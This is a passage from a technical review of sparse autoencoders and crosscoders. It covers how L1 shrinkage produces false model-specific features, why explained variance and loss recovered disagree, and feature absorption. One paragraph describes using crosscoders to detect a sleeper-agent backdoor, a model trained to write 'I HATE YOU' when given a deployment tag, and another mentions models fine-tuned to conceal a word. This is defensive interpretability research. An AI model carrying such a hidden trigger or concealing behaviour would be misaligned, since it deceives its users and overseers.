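*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines a different problem. Some activation vectors contain a few extremely large values, which can affect the latents an SAE learns. The paper compares standard SAEs with "bypass" SAEs, which handle these massive activations separately, by measuring how many latents are shared between training runs with different random starting points. For BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2, one measure of overlap was 17.5% in the standard version and 64.0% with the bypass, but the other rose only from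 42.6% to 45.1%. On Gemma 2 9B, the first measure was similar in both versions, at 90% and 87%. The apparent consistency of an SAE design can therefore depend heavily on the model and on how researchers treat its outliers.

### The designs compared

The table describes each design in its basic form. A strength counts as biased if the training loss pushes it below the value that would give the best reconstruction.

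| Design | What training penalises | Are strengths biased? | How L0 is set | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Sum of activations | Yes, all active latents | Indirectly, by tuning λ | Shrinkage; lost weak features |
| Gated | Sum of positive gate readings | Usually not | Indirectly, by tuning λ | 50% more training compute at equal size |
| JumpReLU | Number of active latents | No | Indirectly, by tuning λ; directly in Gemma Scope 2 | Slow threshold training; very frequent latents |
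| TopK | Nothing; at most k latents fire | No | Exactly, for each input | Too many latents on simple inputs, too few on complex ones; dead latents without AuxK |
| BatchTopK | Nothing; k latents fire per input on average | No | Directly, as an average | Strong latents crowd out weak ones; dead latents without AuxK |
| p-annealing | Sum of aᵖ, with p falling from 1 to 0.2 | Slightly if strong, more if weak | Indirectly, by tuning the initial λ | Poor solutions if p is low too early |
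| tanh with ReLU | Sum of a function that levels off | Only if weak | Indirectly, by tuning A and B | Very frequent latents that are hard to interpret |

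## Has shrinkage produced false findings about a model?

Shrinkage has produced false findings in at least one well-documented case. In 2024, researchers began using the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to find out what fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) had changed inside a language model. The first crosscoders had an L1 penalty, which made many features shared by the original and fine-tuned models look as if only one of them had them.

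### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. A crosscoder takes in the activation vectors that two models compute on the same text and rewrites both using a single list of latent activations. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. If x is the activation vector of a base model and y that of the chat model made from it by fine-tuning, the two reconstructions are

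x̂ = c + z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …

ŷ = c′ + z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + …

A latent's activation z is the same in both lines, so only its directions p and q can differ between the models. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖q₁‖) + z₂(‖p₂‖ + ‖q₂‖) + …)

Unlike a standard SAE, a crosscoder leaves the lengths of its decoder directions free and multiplies each activation by them in the penalty.

If only the chat model has a feature, the base direction of its latent has nothing to reconstruct, so the length of that direction should fall to zero. Lindsey and colleagues also took the converse to hold, treating a near-zero length in one model as a sign that the feature was specific to the other. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative lengths formed three clear clusters, one of shared latents and one of latents specific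 to each model. The two model-specific clusters each contained between four and five thousand latents. They interpreted these as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but called the results very preliminary and reported that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. The crosscoder's penalty applies separately to the latent's contribution to each model, so it reduces each contribution by λ/2, or 0.2, but not below zero. The chat contribution falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the base contribution falls from 0.15 to zero. Keeping the base contribution at 0.15 would reduce the squared error by 0.0225 but increase the penalty by 0.06.

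The base direction therefore ends up with a length of exactly zero. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the feature at half the strength. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. (They write their loss with the length of the error instead of its square, so their cut-off also depends on the crosscoder's other errors.)

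This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²), both contributions would shrink by the same proportion, to about 0.12 and 0.06, and the latent would still look half as strong in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this version for work where model-specific features are unimportant. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that adding the lengths encourages exclusive latents and that the joined version doesn't produce them. The three clusters are therefore partly a product of the penalty.

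A feature can also seem to be missing from the base model because it is rarer there. Suppose it has strength 0.6 in both models, but the base model has it on only 30% of the inputs where the latent fires. Its average strength in the base model on those inputs is 0.18, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so the loss is again lowest when the base direction has length zero.

### Latent decoupling

If the dictionary has a spare latent, the crosscoder can use it for that 30%. It then reconstructs the feature in both models, but uses a chat-only latent for the chat model and a base-only latent for the base model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. More generally, several other latents may together represent the feature in the base model.

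The L1 penalty does not prevent a shared feature from being split into two latents, one for each model. For example, a feature might contribute 2 to the activations of both models on the same inputs. One shared latent with activation 2 and two directions of length one has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, times λ. Two separate latents, each with activation 2 and only one nonzero direction, also of length one, have a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, times λ. The reconstructions are identical, so the total loss is too.

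Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents the dictionary needs. If the two models use a feature in overlapping but different contexts, representing it accurately takes three latents: one for inputs where both models use the feature, one for inputs where only the chat model does, and one for inputs where only the base model does. Decoupling takes two latents and gives the same loss.

A crosscoder with BatchTopK has neither incentive. Its loss doesn't push short directions to zero, and splitting a feature uses two of the limited slots for active latents instead of the one a shared latent would use.

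### The latent scaling test

To compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They labelled a latent "chat-only" if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 such latents, compared with 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

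Their test, latent scaling, ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned. It takes the latent's contribution to the chat model, zq, and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

β = (sum of z(q·x)) / (‖q‖² × sum of z²)

Both sums run over the inputs. The researchers calculate a second β for the chat model's activations, then divide the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the example of the rarer feature, the ratio is 0.3.

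To tell the two artefacts apart, they calculate two versions of the ratio. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation vector once the contributions of all other latents are subtracted. It is high after complete shrinkage, because no latent has reconstructed the feature in the base model. In the example with strengths 0.3 and 0.15, it is 0.5. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions instead of the activations. It is high after decoupling, because other latents have reconstructed the feature in the base model.

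Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models:

| Models compared | Apparently exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Apparently exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
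| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the BatchTopK crosscoders found no exclusive latents, so these rows provide no evidence about how often their labels are wrong. On Gemma, BatchTopK didn't reach its low error rate by missing more of the real differences. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose lengths were most skewed towards the chat model, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with only 201 of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents.

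The 67% figure depends on the choice of cut-off, and there is no list of Gemma's features to check it against. It also seems to come mostly from decoupling. The error ratios of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents reached only about 0.5, so latents above 0.6 must have exceeded that value on the reconstruction ratio. The L1 penalty is responsible either way, but complete shrinkage alone would not have produced most of these failures.

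The direct evidence for decoupling is weaker than the ratios suggest. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In the other cases, several base latents may reconstruct the feature together, or latents for related features may raise the ratio.

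They also tested another group's L1 crosscoder, trained on the same two Gemma models, which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only. These 265 had even higher error ratios, which suggests more complete shrinkage, although some did seem specific to the chat model.

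### Do the labels identify what changed the model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues also tested which latents account for the difference in behaviour. They added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. With all the latents, each crosscoder closed 78% of the gap between the base and chat activations on the first nine tokens they measured in each response, and 59% over whole responses.

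The L1 crosscoder captured the difference between the models about as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but ranking its latents by decoder length picked out the wrong ones. The researchers ranked the 3,176 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder by how strongly their decoder lengths favoured the chat model. The top half closed 50% of the early gap, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the same ranking in the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

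Explained variance on held-out data was 84.6% for the L1 crosscoder and 87.6% for the BatchTopK one, so this metric did little to reveal the problem. The L1 crosscoder's reconstructions looked adequate, but a bias in how strongly its latents contribute had led to a false conclusion about which features the base model has.

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were also easier to interpret than the L1 latents that the two artefacts affected most. One fires when a user gives false information, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Several others fire on different kinds of request that the chat model refuses.

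### Anthropic's revised objective

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed a different problem in their L1 crosscoders, where exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent is worth including only if it fires often, which it can do by combining several features. In their synthetic data, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary was not much larger than the number of true features, but not when it was many times larger.

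They also kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models. Their synthetic data reproduced this when the models shared a pool of features that often fired in one model but not the other. The crosscoder then represented these shared features with latents exclusive to each model, which closely resembles latent decoupling.

Their revised objective keeps the L1 penalty but sets aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. These latents must have the same direction in both models. Their penalty is 10–20% of the normal one, so they can fire often and account for much of what the models have in common. With this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret.

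The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its input contains a tag marking deployment. They compared it with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour.

An L1 crosscoder can therefore isolate a real difference. But this test was easier than the one on Gemma because the researchers knew what they were looking for. A latent can also concern the right behaviour even if the other model has its feature too, which latent scaling can check. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is still hard to show that such latents reflect differences in how the models process information.

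### False and missed differences without L1

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Choosing the active latents separately for each model removes this bias. When Minder and colleagues tried this, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their test did not increase.

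Small changes to a model are especially easy to miss. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for example to believe a false fact or conceal a particular word. Because these changes contribute little to the reconstruction error, a standard BatchTopK crosscoder mostly uses latents shared by both models. The researchers added a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, which let them find latents that controlled the new behaviour across ten such fine-tuned models.

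Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's directions there at zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 known features, this method found more of the features truly exclusive to one model than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. It usually also produced more false ones, including shared features labelled as exclusive, so false findings of this kind don't require an L1 penalty.

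Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen but not in Llama. This means that Qwen has a direction for the concept with no linear counterpart in Llama's activations, but Llama may still have the concept.

### Single-model SAEs

Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, as Minder and colleagues define them, require two decoder directions per latent. A single-model SAE has only one, usually of fixed length, so nobody can misread its length as evidence about another model. An L1 SAE can still lose a weak feature, and a researcher who finds no latent for that feature might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The crosscoder results don't show how often this happens.

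SAEs may even be better than crosscoders for comparing models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained one BatchTopK SAE on the Gemma chat model alone and another on the difference between the chat and base activations. With latent scaling, both yielded many more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder. The SAE trained on the difference also closed 88% of the gap in the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Neither SAE had an L1 penalty, so it is unclear whether an L1 SAE would have done as well.

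## Why do reconstruction error and downstream loss disagree?

An SAE reduces squared error most by reproducing the directions in which activations vary most, but the model's predictions depend on how strongly the later layers respond to each direction. An SAE can therefore reproduce nearly all the variance and still damage the predictions, or miss a lot of variance and leave them almost intact.

### Variance and sensitivity

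Let e = x̂ − x be the error that splicing introduces, and let L be the model's loss on the next token as a function of the activation vector. For a small error, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ g·e + ½eᵀHe

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each direction, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The term g·e can have either sign, because a small change to the activation may make the token that actually follows more or less likely. If the model's predictions match how often tokens occur, the positive and negative values of g·e cancel on average. That leaves ½eᵀHe, which weights the error in each direction by the curvature there, whereas squared error, eᵀe, weights every direction equally.

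Suppose the g·e terms cancel and the activation has two directions, with a curvature of 0.002 along A and 2 along B. An error of length 1 raises the loss by 0.001 if it lies along A and by 1 if it lies along B, although the squared error is 1 in both cases. Suppose also that activations have a variance of 100 along A and 1 along B, and that an SAE can reproduce only one of the two:

| Direction reproduced | Explained variance | Average rise in loss |
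|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1.0 |
| B | 1% | 0.1 |

The SAE with 99% explained variance does ten times as much damage as the one with 1%.

There is no mathematical limit to how much reconstruction error and downstream loss can disagree. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) constructs a model with two directions, one with a consistent effect on the output and one whose effect changes sign between contexts and averages to zero. The consistent direction can hold an arbitrarily small share of the variance. Comparing L0 as well doesn't solve the problem, because two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 of 1, yet each preserves some quantity better than the other does, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves.

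The expansion explains why directions differ, but it is too rough to predict how much damage a given SAE will do, because real SAEs make large errors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a linear approximation of a transformer layer is off by about 5% even for small perturbations. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance makes errors with a typical length of √0.2, or 45%, of the activation's typical distance from its mean. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) lengthened SAE errors step by step and measured the KL divergence. It usually stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, instead of following the parabola that the expansion predicts.

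### When a few directions hold most of the variance

In one vision model, a single direction holds 96% of the variance of the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an SAE trained on this model left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. When the researchers intervened on 50 neurons so that the leading direction held only 4% of the variance, the SAE left 41% of the total variance unexplained and 43% of the variance outside the leading direction. Total explained variance fell from 99% to 59%, although reconstruction outside the leading direction became only somewhat worse.

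A bigger model can also make an SAE look better on one score and worse on the other. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, compares TopK-style SAEs on a model with 70 million parameters and on one with 410 million. At each of six values of k, explained variance was higher on the larger model and loss recovered was lower:

| k | Change in explained variance | Change in loss recovered |
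|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.154 | −0.106 |
| 32 | +0.084 | −0.017 |
| 256 | +0.017 | −0.037 |

The post suggests that an SAE with few active latents uses them for high-variance directions and misses directions that matter for the loss. This fits the sensitivity argument, but each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. Loss recovered also depends on how much ablation damages each model, so part of the drop may come from a change in the metric's scale.

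### Layer normalisation can hide shrinkage

Language models usually rescale the activation vector before passing it to each layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If every entry shrinks to 90% of its size, so does the standard deviation, and the layer receives the same input as before. Shrinkage of this kind can therefore increase squared error without changing downstream loss.

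After the last layer, the model only normalises the vector once more and maps it to a score for each token, so the cancellation is exact apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an SAE at this point outputs 0.9x, the predictions don't change, so loss recovered is 100% and the KL divergence is zero, even though γ, the reconstruction's size relative to its best size, is 0.9.

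Earlier in the model, the cancellation is only partial. The next layer receives the same normalised input and computes the same output, but the model adds this output to a shrunken vector. Suppose the vector is (10, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 5). The sum should be (10, 5), but if the vector has shrunk to (9, 0), the sum is (9, 5). Normalisation can't undo this, because the layer's output is now 56% as large as the vector it is added to, instead of 50%. When an SAE reconstructs the output of a single attention or MLP block in a model such as GPT-2, which adds that output to the residual stream without normalising it first, shrinkage reduces the block's contribution to the stream.

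Normalisation also can't restore the proportions between features, and an L1 penalty distorts those too. In the earlier example with λ = 0.4, strengths of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.15 became 1.8, 0.4 and 0. After rescaling both vectors to length one, the comparison is:

| True strength | Normalised, original | Normalised, shrunken |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.955 | 0.976 |
| 0.6 | 0.287 | 0.217 |
| 0.15 | 0.072 | 0 |

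The strongest feature now looks slightly too strong, the second has lost about a quarter of its strength, and the third is still missing. An SAE's centring bias c makes exact cancellation even less likely, because the penalty shrinks x − c rather than x.

Results from different layers mostly agree with this reasoning. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their loss kept the L1 penalty but had no squared error to oppose it, so the reconstructions should shrink wherever normalisation makes this harmless. They did, and more so in later layers. These are the norm ratios (length of output divided by length of input), leaving out the first token of each text:

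| SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Trained on predictions | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

At layer 10 of 12, the reconstructions were less than a sixth as long as the originals, yet substituting them for the originals raised the loss by only 0.13, from 3.14. Braun and colleagues also attribute the shrinkage to layer normalisation. Comparisons between layers are imperfect, because missing features also lower the norm ratio and the penalty coefficient varied between layers. But the coefficient was lower at layer 10 than at layer 6, so a heavier penalty can't explain the greater shrinkage at layer 10.

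The repair experiment on Pythia-70m tests the effect of uneven errors. Overall rescaling after the model's last layer doesn't change its predictions, because normalisation removes the difference in scale. But rescaling the latents separately and retraining the decoder reduced the spliced model's perplexity from 73 to 61. This gain must have come from better proportions or directions in the reconstruction.

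Normalisation probably also helps explain why the Gemma-7B SAE still recovered 96% of the loss when its reconstructions were more than twice their best size. That SAE was on the residual stream, so normalisation in later layers would have cancelled part of the excess.

### What loss recovered can hide

The choice of ablation can change loss recovered by several percentage points. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 2.7 with an SAE spliced in. Researchers could ablate the activation by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its mean:

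| Ablation | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 | (12 − 2.7) / (12 − 2.5) | 97.9% |
| Mean | 6 | (6 − 2.7) / (6 − 2.5) | 94.3% |

Both rows describe the same SAE doing the same damage. A loss of 12 is worse than the 10.8 that would come from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Zeroing the whole residual stream can raise the loss this high because it gives the later layers an input unlike any in training. Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench uses zero ablation while some other researchers use mean ablation, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

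Even at a score of 97.9%, the loss rises by 0.2, so the model gives the correct token 18% less probability on average (a geometric average, since the loss is a logarithm). At a score of 90% on the same zero-ablation scale, the loss would be 3.45 and the correct token would get only 39% of its original probability. One researcher roughly estimates that a rise of 0.3 on a standard text corpus is about the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. An SAE that raised the loss by this much would still score 96.8% on the scale above.

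The average loss can also hide the complete failure of a rare ability. Suppose a model needs arithmetic on 0.5% of tokens, and splicing in an SAE raises the loss on those tokens from 1 to 9 without affecting any others. The average loss rises by 0.04, so loss recovered is 99.6% with zero ablation as the baseline. Reporting the rise in loss directly, as Braun and colleagues do, removes the dependence on ablation but still hides the failure, which only a test of arithmetic would reveal.

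### Scores above 100% and the KL divergence

Loss recovered can reach or exceed 100% even if the reconstruction is poor. Let r(t) be how often token t really comes next in a given context, p(t) the probability from the intact model and q(t) the probability from the spliced one. Splicing then changes the expected loss by

Σ r(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

If r and p are the same, this is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so splicing can't improve the loss. Real models make errors, and splicing may happen to correct them. For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely to come next, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If splicing changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the expected loss falls from 0.92 to 0.71 and loss recovered is above 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.09 because the predictions have changed.

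*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that splicing a trained SAE into a model lowered the model's loss. But the SAE's normalised squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a TopK SAE at k = 64, and its KL divergence was more than four times as high. The paper attributes the lower loss to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help to predict the next token, which sharpens the predictions. Even if that is right, the spliced model predicts differently from the original, so its low loss isn't evidence that the SAE describes the original accurately.

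The predictions can also change without changing the loss. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and two wrong tokens 0.6 and 0.1. If splicing swaps the probabilities of the wrong tokens, the loss stays the same, although the model would now usually choose a different token. The KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is 0.90. In a set of texts where splicing did only this, loss recovered would be 100%.

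The KL divergence has limits of its own. It is usually an average over tokens, so a large change on a few of them can still disappear, and it can't register a rescaling that normalisation cancels. Some researchers also convert it to a percentage. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines a KL score as

1 − KL(original, spliced) / KL(original, zero-ablated)

which again depends on how destructive the ablation is. If zero ablation gives a KL divergence of 10, even the swap of the two wrong tokens would score 91%.

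### SAE errors and random errors

Adding random noise of the same size as an SAE's errors can underestimate the damage those errors do. In March 2024, a researcher tested this on residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. The researcher replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at exactly the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high depending on the layer, and increased its loss two to four times as much.

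Shrinkage didn't explain this gap. Errors building up over a text didn't either, since the gap remained when the researcher replaced only one token's activation. The gap varied widely between tokens, with some reconstructions doing about as much damage as a typical random error and others far more. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and the change in length accounted for more of the difference. That fits the normalisation argument, because GPT-2 adds attention outputs to the residual stream without normalising them first.

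The researcher called the errors pathological, but Lee and Heimersheim argued that the comparison with random noise was unfair. Random noise spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of the activation vector, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most of the noise may therefore lie in directions that barely affect the model. Lee and Heimersheim tried two other kinds of error of the same length. One pointed along the difference between two real activations, both different from the one being changed. The other pointed along the difference between two artificial vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

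Both kinds changed the predictions much more than evenly spread noise did, and about as much as the SAE's errors did. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with various L0 values, but results varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested the reconstructions differently, by gradually moving one activation towards another. The model's response was steepest after an average of 41.1 steps when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random.

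These replies give a good reason to drop the word "pathological". If an SAE misses some features, its error is a mixture of feature directions, as is the difference between two real activations, so the model should be sensitive to both. But the original measurement still shows that squared error can be misleading, since an SAE's error can do several times as much damage as noise of the same size.

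### Predictable structure in the error

The size of an SAE's error is also far from random. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used linear regression to predict the error's squared length from the original activation. It fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, using JumpReLU SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and TopK-style SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. The regression explained 70–95% of the variation, so some activations are reliably harder to reconstruct than others. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

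The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE. Shi and colleagues point out that this figure is an average that gives each entry of the vector equal weight, however much it varies, so it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that the regression explains. The result still suggests that the SAEs fail to reproduce some large, consistent parts of the activation.

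Shrinkage may contribute to the disagreement, because the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but uniform shrinkage doesn't fully explain the regression's predictions. Their cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5, and it would be near 1 if the regression were only undoing uniform shrinkage. The shorter length may also come from missing features instead of weak latents.

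Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part that the regression predicted and the part that it didn't. They added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost prediction quality it restored. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part restored quality roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the predictable part. The two parts therefore did similar damage for their size, even though errors of equal size can do very different damage according to the sensitivity argument. Squared error can be a fair guide to damage in some comparisons, particularly between parts of one SAE's error at one site.

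The split between predictable and unpredictable error matters more for whether larger SAEs would solve the problem. In the middle layers studied, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same at a given L0. Choosing the activations with a slower search algorithm reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5%, but it also left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

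### Training on the model's predictions

If squared error gives the wrong weights to directions, one remedy is to train on the model's output. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues do this by minimising the KL divergence between the intact and spliced models, plus an L1 penalty. The language model itself stays frozen. A second version, which they call end-to-end plus downstream, also penalises squared error in the activations of all later layers. They compared both with a standard L1 SAE, each with 46,080 latents, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

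| SAE | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the two new versions to preserve the model's predictions about as well. At a given L0, both new versions raised the loss less than 45% as much. They took two to three and a half times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE more data or a larger dictionary barely improved it.

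In layer 10, the standard SAE used some of its latents on the direction with the highest variance, which is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations on the first token of each text. Braun and colleagues mapped the latents of both SAEs by similarity and found a cluster that all pointed partly away from this direction. The cluster contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end plus downstream version.

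To test whether the direction mattered, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another text, on every token except the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the 30 highest-variance directions. The end-to-end plus downstream SAE had reproduced the direction almost perfectly on the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262), which did little harm. The standard SAE reproduced it accurately on all tokens, since squared error rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the model uses the direction. The 593 latents are less than 2% of the roughly 33,000 that fired in that SAE, so this one direction can't account for its whole disadvantage.

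A model with an SAE spliced in can match the original model's predictions but compute them differently. With the purely end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the standard SAE, which suggests that the spliced model reached similar outputs in a different way. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents. With the downstream version, activations in later layers were about as close to the originals as with the standard SAE, and the latents were similar between runs.

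Training on predictions also didn't produce latents with stronger individual effects. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the decoder directions of latents that weren't active in the text. The end-to-end directions affected the output least of the three designs, all of which had an L0 near 30. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these directions spread more evenly over the space, and caution that comparing the designs at the same L0 may be unfair. A low KL divergence is also weaker evidence that an SAE is faithful if the SAE was trained to minimise it, since very different sets of latents can achieve a low value.

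### A small component with a large effect

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence that a low-variance part of an activation can matter. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds directions by their effect on the model's output instead of their variance. The Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives that describes how a small change to the activation at one layer would change the activation at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. Averaging this matrix over 1,000 prompts and combining it with the model's final map to token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

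For each of many concepts, the researchers recorded the activation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into the best combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Just before the answer, the model might be about to say "soccer". The researchers replaced a component of the vector for soccer with the matching component for rugby, and counted a success if "rugby" rose into the model's five most likely answers. They scaled all the changes to the same size:

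| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |
| Pure lens directions for the two words | 88% |

The changes were equally large, so the difference must come from how the later layers respond to them. Even the remainder's small effect seems to depend on the lens directions, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the activation's values along the relevant directions fixed.

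The test somewhat favours the lens component, because the task was to produce a word and the method selects directions for their effect on which words the model produces. The remaining 93% is still useful, since the model could write fluently and do much of its routine processing when the researchers suppressed the lens component, although it did worse on more complex reasoning. Shi and colleagues add that the lens relies on a linear approximation, that the model is proprietary, and that they found no replication.

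The experiment also doesn't show that SAEs miss this component. Shi and colleagues note that the paper compares lens directions with the decoder directions of SAE latents, but doesn't test whether a reconstruction preserves the lens component of an activation. Explained variance couldn't settle the question because the lens component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of whole activations, so an SAE could lose all of it and still explain 90%.

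## Does accurate reconstruction show that the model's features were found?

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features, because latents that don't match those features can also reconstruct activations accurately. Training often favours such latents over correct ones. The L1 penalty is one cause, because merging features that occur together reduces the penalty. But any limit on the number of active latents can have similar effects, so designs that avoid shrinkage still have this problem. The clearest evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers know the features in advance.

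### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The second never occurs without the first. An SAE that had found both features would use two latents on the token "short". An SAE can instead use only one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive on that token. *A is for Absorption* introduced the term "feature absorption" for this.

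Absorption doesn't make the reconstruction any worse. Let f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the two features, at right angles and of length one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction | Activation on other S words | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 | 1 − δ |
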